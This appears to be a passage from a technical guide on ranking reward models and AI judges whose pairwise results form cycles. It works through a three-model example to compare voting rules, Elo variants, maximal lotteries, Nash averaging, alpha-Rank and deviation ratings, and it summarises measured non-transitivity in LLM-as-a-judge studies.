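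When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks candidates in the same order as their total wins. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, in this case, the ratings fit best exactly when each candidate's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If X has a higher fitted strength than Y, the model predicts that X beats Y more than half the time and does better than Y against every other opponent. X therefore has a higher predicted total, and so more actual wins.

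Unequal numbers of comparisons break this link. Comparing B with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs gives the Bradley-Terry order B, C, A, while comparing C with A only a tenth as often as the others gives A, B, C. The win rates are the same throughout, but the fit gives more weight to pairs with more data. When the numbers of comparisons are unequal but there is no cycle, Bradley-Terry has an advantage over raw win totals because it accounts for the strength of each candidate's opponents. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing* notes that if some pairs never meet, the two rankings can differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

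The Borda order can also depend on a candidate that has no chance of winning. A comes last in the example, but without A, B would rank above C, which it beats in 55% of their comparisons. Baldwin's and Nanson's methods, which both eliminate candidates by Borda score, therefore disagree. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Baldwin's method as removing the lowest scorer in each round and Nanson's as removing everyone below the average. Baldwin's method removes A, then C, and B wins. The average total is 1, so Nanson's method removes A and B together, and C wins.

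A candidate's Copeland count is the number of opponents it beats. Here each reward model beats one other, so all three tie. The tie correctly reflects the cycle but doesn't help the developer choose. The count also ignores margins, so C's large win over A counts the same as B's narrow win over C. If B's win rate against C fell from 55% to 49%, C would beat both opponents and rank first alone.

The Copeland count always ranks a Condorcet winner first, but Borda and Elo may not. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented pentathlon in which C beats both A and B in most events, but Elo gives C and A the same rating. Such a tie arises, for example, when C wins 60% of the time against each opponent and A wins 80% of the time against B, because the win rates of C and A then both add up to 1.2.

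A different advantage of the Borda count is that a candidate who wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins when the sets are combined. Lanctot and colleagues cite a proof that no rule which always returns a definite result can guarantee both this and first place for a Condorcet winner.

The choice of ranking method can also affect how well a ranking predicts new results. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, using about nine tenths of a set of 31,049 games. They then tested how well each ranking predicted the finishing order in the remaining 3,000 games, and repeated this for 50 random divisions of the data. Copeland had the lowest error, Elo's was significantly higher, and Borda's was significantly higher still. Diplomacy involves shifting alliances, so this result does not establish that Copeland would be the best way to rank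 reward models.

A fourth rule, Kemeny's, picks the order that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. In the example this is C, A, B, which contradicts only B's narrow win over C. Borda and Bradley-Terry give C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three pairwise results. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, note that Kemeny's rule also puts a Condorcet winner first, but that finding the best order becomes computationally intractable when there are many candidates.

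### Adding copies of a candidate

A clone is a copy that performs identically to the original against every other candidate. Pools of reward models can easily contain near-clones, such as checkpoints from one training run. Suppose that somebody adds copies of B, and that copies split their comparisons with each other evenly. The average win rates become:

| Number of Bs in the pool | A | Each B | C |
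|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 51.3% |

Two extra copies of B move first place from C to A. The results between A, B and C are unchanged, but A now beats three opponents and C loses to three. Bradley-Terry strengths change order in the same way, because every pair still meets equally often. Five extra copies of C, in a pool with one A and one B, would put B first. The Copeland count is even more sensitive, because a single extra copy of B breaks the three-way tie in A's favour. Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging, which select a probability distribution over the candidates, avoid this problem.

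Clones can distort Elo ratings even when the comparisons contain no cycle. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the fit now depends mostly on the close contests with B.

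Clones can also help their own developer, for a different reason. Each copy collects its own random sample of votes, so a developer who submits several has more chances of a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Arena, a platform that ranks language models by users' votes. Competition there is so close that the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model ranked 20th. Hays and colleagues simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores as the models' true strengths, and found that some models rose seven or more places after their developer added one clone.

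Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance and to cap each model's score at the lowest score among those the developer ranked above it. A developer then has to guess which copy will get a lucky score. This works because the advantage of submitting copies comes from random error, which would disappear with unlimited votes. It would not help in the example above, because the cap affects only the scores of B's copies. A would still overtake C, and more votes would only make that result more certain.

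Despite these faults, Elo can still be useful where a correct ranking exists. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that choose which agents to compare next and update a ranking after each result. Elo reliably reduced ranking errors on simulated data and on the scores of Atari-playing agents, though a newer method designed to rank Condorcet winners first did significantly better on the Atari scores. The test measured distance from a true ranking, so it doesn't show how well either method would handle a cycle among the leading candidates.

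### Separating ratings from cycles

A developer can measure how much of a margin matrix a set of ratings explains. Jiang and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition, which splits every margin into two parts:

margin of X over Y = (rating of X − rating of Y) + cyclic remainder.

When all pairs have been compared equally often, a candidate's rating is the sum of its margins divided by the number of candidates. A's margins are 0.2 and −0.4, so its rating is −0.2 / 3 = −0.067. B's rating is −0.033 and C's is 0.1. The order is C, B, A once more, because a candidate's summed margins rise and fall with its total wins. These ratings are also the best least-squares fit to the margins. Subtracting the rating differences leaves the cyclic part:

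| Pair | Margin | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.033 | 0.233 |
| B over C | 0.1 | −0.133 | 0.233 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.233 |

In the cyclic part, each candidate gains 0.233 against one opponent and loses 0.233 to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, so this part favours no candidate overall. The rating and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original margins, 0.210. The ratings, which give the ranking C, B, A, account for 0.047 of this total, or 22%, and the cyclic part accounts for 0.163, or 78%. Jiang and colleagues call the cyclic share the cyclicity ratio and use it to check whether a ranking deserves trust.

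The ratio is not a direct test for a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by a margin of 0.2, there is no cycle, but 11% of the squared size is cyclic because ratings that fit the first two margins would require A to beat C by 0.4. With three candidates, a ratio below one third rules out a cycle, a ratio above two thirds guarantees one, and a ratio between those limits is compatible with either.

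In larger pools, the ratio can be low even when the top models form a cycle. Adding a fourth reward model, D, that loses 90% of its comparisons with each of the others lowers the ratio from 78% to 8%, because D's heavy losses fit the ratings well and dominate the total. Choosing among A, B and C is still as hard for the developer as before. Jiang and colleagues give a similar example with food, in which people may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.

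They therefore also examine single triangles of candidates. For each pair, they divide the cyclic flow around the triangle by the difference between the two ratings, and distrust the pair's order if the absolute value of the result is greater than 1. In the running example, the result is 7 for A and B, 1.75 for B and C, and 1.4 for C and A, so all three orderings fail the check. When Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix users' ratings, the cyclicity ratio was 0.30, and only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, failed. Their order also changed with the ranking method.

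A high ratio can come from noise. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* states that margins among m candidates can vary in m(m − 1)/2 independent ways, of which (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 are cyclic. If the candidates are all equally good and the measured margins are pure sampling error, the cyclic part's average share is (m − 2)/m, which is a third for three candidates and 80% for ten. A developer should compare the measured ratio with what chance alone would produce. Okahara and colleagues instead estimate the strengths and the cyclic part together in one Bayesian model, which also estimates the uncertainty in each.

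*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of language models' pairwise judgments, describes splitting comparison results into a part consistent with a ranking, a "curl" part made of three-way cycles, and a "harmonic" part that no set of three candidates reveals. The harmonic part can be nonzero only if some pairs have not been compared. For example, suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W, all by the same margin, and nobody has compared W with Y or X with Z. The four results form a cycle, but no three of the candidates have all been compared with one another.

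Balduzzi and colleagues apply the decomposition to log-odds instead of margins. On that scale, Elo can reproduce all the win rates if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three candidates sum to zero. In the running example they sum to 1.45, and the cyclic share is 76% instead of 78%. The choice of scale matters more for very one-sided contests, because the log-odds of a 100% win rate are infinite.

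### Multidimensional Elo

Since one rating per candidate cannot represent a cycle, Balduzzi and colleagues add more numbers. In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, or mElo, each candidate has a rating r and two further coordinates, a and b. The model replaces the difference in ratings in the Bradley-Terry formula with

r(X) − r(Y) + a(X)b(Y) − b(X)a(Y).

Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of the whole expression, so the two predicted chances always add up to 1. If a and b are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the extra term is positive when the shortest turn from X to Y around the origin is anticlockwise. Three points spaced evenly around a circle therefore produce rock-paper-scissors. These values reproduce the running example:

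| | r | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.147 | 0.748 | 0 |
| B | −0.068 | −0.374 | 0.648 |
| C | 0.216 | −0.374 | −0.648 |

For A against B, the ratings contribute −0.079 and the extra term 0.485. The total of 0.406 gives A a 60% chance of winning. The corresponding probabilities for the other two pairs are 55% and 70%. More pairs of coordinates let the model represent several overlapping cycles.

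Balduzzi and colleagues tried this version on eight Go programs, seven variants of AlphaGo and one called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle. An AlphaGo variant with a value network beat a variant with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network variant 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these pairs. mElo predicted all three winners, with predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and about 55%. Over all eight programs, the root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed win rates was 0.35 for mElo and 0.85 for Elo.

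Part of that improvement comes from mElo having more parameters. Eight programs form 28 pairs, which mElo fits with 24 parameters and Elo with eight. The Go results show that mElo can represent a real cycle, but they are weaker evidence that it would predict contests left out of the fit. With three reward models, mElo has nine parameters to fit three win rates, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that it can predict new comparisons.

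mElo also leaves the choice of a winner where it was. It can tell a developer which reward model is likely to win a given contest, but a ranking has to come from r alone, and that again gives C, B, A. The ratings are still sensitive to clones. If the developer averages the log-odds over a pool with two extra copies of B, A has the highest rating, even though the win rates between A, B and C are unchanged.

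*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains that mElo fits Elo ratings first and then looks for cycles in what remains, whereas "disc ratings" give each player a skill score u and a consistency score v. The predicted advantage of X over Y is u(X)v(Y) − v(X)u(Y). If every player has a consistency of 1, this is the ordinary difference in ratings. If consistencies differ but are all positive, the player with the higher ratio of skill to consistency is the favourite, so the players can still be ranked even though their exact win rates may not fit Elo. Cycles require some consistency scores to have opposite signs. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), which proposed disc ratings, notes that the scores are harder to interpret than Elo ratings when the game is not transitive.

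*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds the same kind of formula into a reward model. The network gives each response a scalar reward and a vector, and the comparison of two responses adds a cyclic term to the difference in rewards. The network reads each response only once, so scoring K responses takes K passes, while a judge that reads them in pairs needs on the order of K² passes. An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only vectors, and the paper proves that with any fixed number of dimensions, this design allows some cycles for which no further response can beat every member. Adding a scalar reward solves this, because a high enough reward outweighs any cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the combined model outperformed both Bradley-Terry and the vector-only design, but the gain the paper highlights, with the small base model Gemma-2B-it, was only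 1.23%.

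## Equilibrium methods for populations with cycles

Every ranking of A, B and C in the running example contradicts at least one pairwise result. Equilibrium methods avoid this by giving each candidate a probability instead of a rank. Suppose a developer and a rival each choose a reward model from the same pool, without knowing the other's choice, and the oracle compares the two. If the rival knows that the developer always chooses C, it will choose B, which beats C. Similarly, it will choose A against B, and C against A. The developer can protect itself only by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on the margins.

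### The margin matrix as a game

Let the developer's payoff be the margin of its reward model over the rival's. The rival's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same pool. A lottery is a probability distribution over the pool. If the developer uses lottery p and the rival uses lottery q, the developer's expected margin is the sum, over all pairs X and Y, of

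p(X) × q(Y) × margin of X over Y.

A maximal lottery is one whose expected margin is zero or more against every candidate in the pool. Germain Kreweras considered them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. Maximal lotteries are also called von Neumann winners, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes them as "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

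If both players use the same lottery p, the expected margin is zero. By skew symmetry, p(X)p(Y) times the margin of X over Y cancels p(Y)p(X) times the margin of Y over X for each pair. The rival can therefore hold the developer to zero by copying its lottery. The developer can also copy the rival, so the rival cannot force it below zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold it. This common amount, the value of the game, must be zero. Some lottery therefore guarantees an expected margin of at least zero, so every margin matrix has a maximal lottery.

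A margin of zero corresponds to a win rate of 50%, counting ties as half a win. A reward model drawn from a maximal lottery therefore wins at least 50% of the time, on average, against any candidate or mixture of candidates in the pool. The guarantee does not cover candidates outside the pool.

### The weights in a three-way cycle

Suppose A beats B by x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z. A maximal lottery must satisfy three conditions:

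- against A: z × p(C) − x × p(B) ≥ 0
- against B: x × p(A) − y × p(C) ≥ 0
- against C: y × p(B) − z × p(A) ≥ 0

Multiply the left-hand sides by y, z and x respectively and add them. Everything cancels, leaving zero. Numbers that are all at least zero can add up to zero only if each of them is zero, so the lottery exactly ties with every candidate. Solving the equations gives

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = y : z : x.

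Each candidate's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the running example, x = 0.2, y = 0.1 and z = 0.4, so the weights are 1/7 on A, 4/7 on B and 2/7 on C. The lottery's win rate against C, for instance, is 1/7 × 30% + 4/7 × 55% + 2/7 × 50% = 50%.

C is the Borda winner, but B gets twice as much weight as C in the lottery. The Borda count gives every opponent equal importance, and C's high total comes mostly from its large win over A. That win matters less in the game because a rival has little reason to choose A. B's weight is large because the lottery must break even against C. A loses to C by 0.4 and B beats C by only 0.1, so B needs four times as much weight as A.

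A candidate's weight therefore does not measure its quality. If C beat A by 0.8 instead of 0.4, C would be stronger, but its weight would fall from 29% to 18%, and B's would rise from 57% to 73%.

The same calculation works when the margins come from voters. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandt gives an example with 12 voters. Four rank the alternatives a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and five rank them c, a, b. The margins are 1/2 for a over b, 1/6 for b over c and 1/3 for c over a, so the maximal lottery assigns probability 1/6 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/2 to c. Although a and c have equal Borda scores, c is three times as likely to be chosen.

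In the running example, randomising raises the developer's guaranteed win rate only slightly, from 45% to 50%. The developer can guarantee 45% by always choosing C, whose worst result is its loss to B. Brandl and colleagues note that a lottery can also describe a division of time or money, so the developer could treat the weights as shares and assign four sevenths of its prompts to B. Averaging the three models' scores would instead create a new reward model, and the developer could not tell from the existing margins how well it performed.

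### Why maximal lotteries handle winners, copies and merged groups well

If one candidate beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery gives it all the weight, because a lottery with any weight on another candidate would have a negative expected margin against the winner. The method therefore randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. How often that happens depends on the population and the size of the pool. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations of 15 voters, using a spatial model of political preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with 50.

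A candidate that does worse than another against every opponent gets no weight. If it had any, moving that weight to the better candidate would give the lottery a positive margin against everyone, which is impossible in a game whose value is zero. Reward model D from the previous section, which loses 90% of its comparisons with each of the others, therefore gets no weight, and including it doesn't change the other weights.

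Adding exact copies of a model also leaves the other models' weights unchanged, because splitting a model's weight among its copies changes no expected margin. With three copies of B in the pool, A still gets 1/7 and C still gets 2/7, while the copies share 4/7.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy a stronger condition, composition consistency. Suppose two versions of B perform identically against A and C, but one beats the other. Together they still get 4/7, and the lottery divides this share as it would if they were the only candidates, so the winning version gets all of it.

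Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, however closely the copy resembles the original. Suppose X and Y tie exactly, so that every mixture of them is a maximal lottery. Adding a near-copy of X that ties with X and beats Y 50.1% of the time leaves Y with no weight. Such a jump requires a tie that allows several maximal lotteries. The running example has only one maximal lottery, so a close enough copy of B would barely change the weights of A and C, though it might take most of B's share.

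There is rarely more than one maximal lottery. Brandl and colleagues report that it is unique whenever an odd number of voters each rank all the candidates without ties, and that the set of margin matrices with several maximal lotteries is negligible.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency, which means that if the same lottery is maximal for two groups, it is also maximal for the combined group. This holds because the combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, and an average of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The Borda count also satisfies population consistency, but of the nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues compared, only maximal lotteries satisfied all three of Condorcet consistency, clone consistency and population consistency.

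Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population consistency and composition consistency, given mild conditions such as continuity. No rule that returns just a winner, or a set of tied winners, can have both. Their original proof described an electorate by the proportions of voters with each preference. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters. The theorem assumes infinitely many possible alternatives, and other rules can satisfy both conditions when the number is finite.

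Population consistency is also a reason to use the margins themselves as payoffs. Kreweras used only their signs, which gives A, B and C one third each. Cubing the margins would give 1% to A, 88% to B and 11% to C. Brandl and Brandt note that the cubed version satisfies composition consistency but not population consistency. The cube of an average generally differs from the average of the cubes, so the argument about merging groups no longer works.

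### Computing the lottery and the bipartisan set

A developer can find a maximal lottery by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses the weights and a number v so as to maximise v, subject to these constraints:

- The weights are zero or more and add up to 1.
- For every candidate Y, the lottery's expected margin against Y is at least v.

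The best possible v is zero, so the solution is a maximal lottery. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of candidates.

Developers can add practical constraints. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, limit the expected cost of running the chosen models. Such a limit can push v below zero. For example, if B is expensive and the developer caps its weight at one half, the best lottery gives A 14%, B 50% and C 36%, and its guaranteed win rate falls from 50% to 49.6%.

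The bipartisan set contains every candidate that gets positive weight in at least one maximal lottery. Some economists call it the essential set when the payoffs are margins rather than just their signs. In a three-way cycle without ties, it contains all three candidates. The set is often small in larger pools. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 candidates in which, on average, fewer than four received any weight.

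Khalaf and colleagues treat the bipartisan set as a natural top tier. A developer who does not want to randomise can use it as a shortlist, but it does not rank the candidates within it. Lanctot and colleagues extend the method to a ranking of tiers. Their iterative version finds a maximal lottery, removes every candidate with positive weight, and repeats the calculation on the rest. With D in the pool, it puts A, B and C in the top tier and D in the next. It still does not rank A, B and C against each other, and their weights can't be used to do so, because a candidate can gain weight by getting worse.

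### How small changes and new candidates alter the lottery

The running example shows how abruptly the weights can change. Here only B's win rate against C varies:

| B's win rate against C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 55% | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| 51% | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As B's win rate against C falls toward 50%, B's weight rises to about two thirds. Below 50%, the cycle disappears, C becomes the Condorcet winner, and B's weight drops to zero. A developer would need about 10,000 comparisons for an observed win rate of 51% to be two standard errors above 50%. With fewer, sampling error could easily decide whether B gets most of the weight or none.

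The guaranteed win rate is much more stable than the weights. If no win rate changes by more than two points, the old lottery's win rate against any candidate also changes by at most two points, so it still wins at least 48% of the time. When B's win rate against C falls from 51% to 49%, the lottery from the third row of the table wins 48.7% of the time against its strongest opponent. The jump in the weights is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses them to judge B, but a minor one for someone who only wants to avoid being beaten.

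This reassurance applies to the combined population but may not hold for the groups within it. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three language models and two groups of users. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, but model 1 beats model 3 among English speakers and loses to it among Spanish speakers. All the margins are 0.6. If English speakers cast 49% of the votes, models 1 and 3 each get just under half the weight in the lottery. If they cast 51%, model 1 gets all the weight. The lottery at 49% wins at least half the time against each model when the groups are combined, but among English speakers it wins only 35% of the time against model 1.

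Khalaf and colleagues propose protecting each group with robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible populations. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) finds separate equilibria for contexts such as code and mathematics.

The lottery also depends on which models are in the pool. If the pool contains only B and C, B gets all the weight because it beats C. Adding A, which beats B but loses easily to C, raises C's weight from zero to 2/7. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses a similar example to prove that adding an alternative can increase the probability of selecting one that was already there. The weight on C guards against A, which makes sense if a rival can choose A. If A is an old checkpoint that nobody would use, it gives C weight for no good reason, and the developer should remove A before calculating the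 lottery.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues developed Nash averaging to evaluate AI agents without letting redundant copies affect the result. Nash averaging uses the log-odds of winning as payoffs instead of margins. In the running example, A's log-odds against B are ln(60/40) = 0.41, B's against C are 0.20, and C's against A are 0.85. The same rule as before gives equilibrium weights of 14% on A, 58% on B and 28% on C. These are close to the maximal lottery's weights because log-odds are almost proportional to margins when contests are not too one-sided.

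When ties allow several equilibria, Nash averaging selects the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is higher for more even distributions. If the pool contains two copies of B, for instance, the method divides B's weight equally between them. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium.

Each candidate's score is then its average log-odds against opponents drawn from this equilibrium. A, B and C all score zero, and D scores −2.2. Candidates with positive weight always tie at zero. No candidate can score above zero, because the equilibrium does not lose on average to anyone. The equilibrium scores zero against itself, and that score is the weighted average of its candidates' scores, which would be negative if any of them scored below zero.

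The tie therefore follows from the mathematics of the equilibrium and does not mean that the candidates are equally good. Candidates with weights of 58% and 14% receive the same score. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump when the data change slightly, though they prove that an old equilibrium remains hard to beat.

The second form of Nash averaging evaluates agents on tasks. One player chooses a distribution over agents to maximize the score, and the other chooses a distribution over tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score under the equilibrium distribution of tasks. Adding copies of a task doesn't change the ratings, since the task player can divide the original task's weight among them.

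Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to 20 agents, including a human baseline, and 54 Atari games. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The human tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had appeared superior on this benchmark because it included too many games that suited them.

Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can discard most of the tasks. Take the earlier example of three reward models tested on coding, medicine and poetry. Add law, where all three are right half the time, and a fourth model, E, that is worse on every other subject:

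| Reward model | Coding | Medicine | Poetry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| E | 60% | 60% | 60% | 51% |

The task player puts all its weight on law, because all four agents do badly there. The agent player then chooses E, the best of the four on law. E ranks first because it leads by one point in a subject where all four are at best barely better than guessing, although the others are 20 points more accurate on average in the remaining subjects.

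Worst-case evaluation can be reasonable when a developer does not know which tasks will matter. But it treats a task as important because scores on it are low, and low scores may only mean that the task is noisy or impossible. Lanctot and colleagues add that scores must be comparable across tasks, and that the result can depend heavily on which agents are included.

### Alpha-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the choice of an equilibrium with a model of evolution. The ranking depends on how long a population spends using each candidate. For a pool of reward models, the process works as follows:

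1. Every member of a population of size m uses the same reward model, for example C.
2. One member switches at random to another model, A or B.
3. Members meet in pairs, and one may copy the other's model. Copying is more likely when the other's model is better. This continues until the new model has either taken over the population or disappeared.
4. Another random switch occurs, and the process repeats. Each candidate's score is the long-run share of time for which the whole population uses it.

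If the payoffs are win rates, the difference in payoff between two models is the margin d of the new one over the old one. The chance that the new model takes over is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if the margin is zero. The number α sets the strength of selection. Nobody has to simulate the population, because these chances form a table of transition probabilities from which a computer can calculate the long-run shares directly.

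With a population of 50, the running example gives:

| Strength of selection α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| 10 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With weaker selection, C leads because B has only a small advantage over it and so replaces it slowly. As α grows, a new model becomes almost certain to take over if it wins its direct comparison and to disappear if it loses. The population then moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A at equal rates, so it spends one third of its time on each, regardless of the size of the margins.

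Omidshafiei and colleagues advise raising α until the ranking stops changing, which produces the three-way tie. They find the same contrast with equilibrium weights in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, where the Nash equilibrium gives the three moves 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, while alpha-Rank with strong selection gives each one third. They explain that an equilibrium is a recommendation for a rational player, whereas alpha-Rank describes which strategies survive. A developer choosing an overseer needs a recommendation, and it is unclear why the survival of reward models in an imaginary population should provide one.

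Alpha-Rank always returns one set of scores, and it remains tractable in games where finding a Nash equilibrium is not. Tractability is less of an advantage for a margin matrix, because linear programming already solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently. Copies of a model also distort the scores. With two copies of B and very strong selection, a population using C is twice as likely to meet a model that can replace it. C's share falls to 20%, the two copies of B get 20% each, and A ranks first with 40%.

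### Deviation ratings

The result of comparing two language models or reward models often depends on the prompt as well as the models. A game can represent this by adding a third player who chooses the prompt or task. This game need not be zero-sum and may have many Nash equilibria that imply different ratings. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend clone invariance to games with any number of players and any payoffs.

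Some of these methods use coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of choices, one for each player. If a mediator draws a combination from this distribution, which everyone knows, no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. The deviation gain of a choice is the average amount a player would gain by always making it instead of following the mediator. In an equilibrium, every deviation gain is zero or less.

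The method selects the equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving. It first finds a distribution that minimises the largest gain a player could get by deviating. Each choice that gives this gain receives it as its rating. The method fixes those ratings and then minimises the largest gain among the remaining choices, continuing until every choice has a rating. Each step is a linear program. Several distributions may produce the same deviation gains, but there is only one set of ratings.

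Adding a copy does not change the deviation ratings. The copy has the same deviation gain as the original under every distribution, so it adds no new restriction. Moving probability between the two also leaves every gain unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings equal Nash averages minus a constant. With margins as the payoffs in the running example, that constant is zero and A, B and C still tie.

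The third player changes the result in the example with law. Marris and colleagues set each model player's payoff to its score on the chosen task minus its opponent's. The task player receives the absolute value of that difference, so it prefers tasks that separate the candidates to tasks that are hard for all of them. Law separates them by at most one point, so A, B and C tie for first and E ranks below them. When Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four language models tied for first.

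Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A task may separate candidates clearly but matter little to users, while a small difference on a safety task may matter a great deal. Clone invariance also prevents a developer from expressing such priorities by repeating tasks. If half of the developer's users ask about medicine, adding copies of the medical task will not increase its influence. The developer has to change the payoffs or use a method that lets it set the weight of each task.

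## How often AI judges contradict themselves

Researchers measure how often a judge's verdicts are cyclic by asking it to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, then counting the groups of three responses that form a cycle. A cycle rate of 5% means little unless we know what rate guessing would produce.

### What guessing would produce

If a judge decides each pair by coin flip, its verdicts on three items form a cycle 25% of the time, as in the earlier example of three equally accurate reward models. The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of items. Four items make six pairs and 64 possible sets of verdicts, but only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking. The other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle.

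The Kendall-Smith coefficient of consistency, which dates from 1940, turns the number of cyclic triples into a score between 0 and 1. *Can LLMs Rank?* applies it to language models. It requires only the number of comparisons each item wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so adding up these numbers gives the triples without a cycle, and the rest are cyclic. The coefficient is

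ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number).

For n items, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Suppose five responses win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. They form ten triples, of which 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 have no cycle. The other two are cyclic, out of a possible five, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Coin flips give these results:

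| Items | Triples | Most that can be cyclic | Chance of at least one cycle | Average ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 97.8% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 99.98% | 0.30 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,120 | almost 100% | 0.09 |

A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore poor for three items but far better than guessing for 30. A judge with a perfect score can still be bad. *Can LLMs Rank?* gives the example of a method that shuffles the items and answers every comparison according to that order. It scores 1 every time, but each new shuffle gives an unrelated ranking. A judge that always picks the longer response also scores 1.

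### Cycles on single instructions

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the stored responses of 20 language models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge normally compares each system with one fixed baseline. Both judges are now several generations old, so the rates below do not describe current models.

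For each pair of responses, the judge's output gives a probability that the first is better. Xu and colleagues asked for each comparison twice in each order and averaged the four probabilities. They then chose four triples of systems and counted the instructions on which the verdicts were inconsistent. Their main count treats a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and a second count ignores ties:

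| Systems | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

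The two counts need different baselines. When a judge can declare ties, it is also inconsistent if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X beats Z. Three pairs can produce 27 combinations of wins, ties and losses, and only 13 fit a ranking that allows ties. A judge that chose among the three outcomes at random would therefore be inconsistent 52% of the time. The 25% baseline applies to the counts of cycles alone, which never exceed 3%.

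GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent on the last triple, whose three systems perform about equally well. When Xu and colleagues extended the analysis to every triple of the 20 systems, inconsistency was again highest where the systems were closest in quality.

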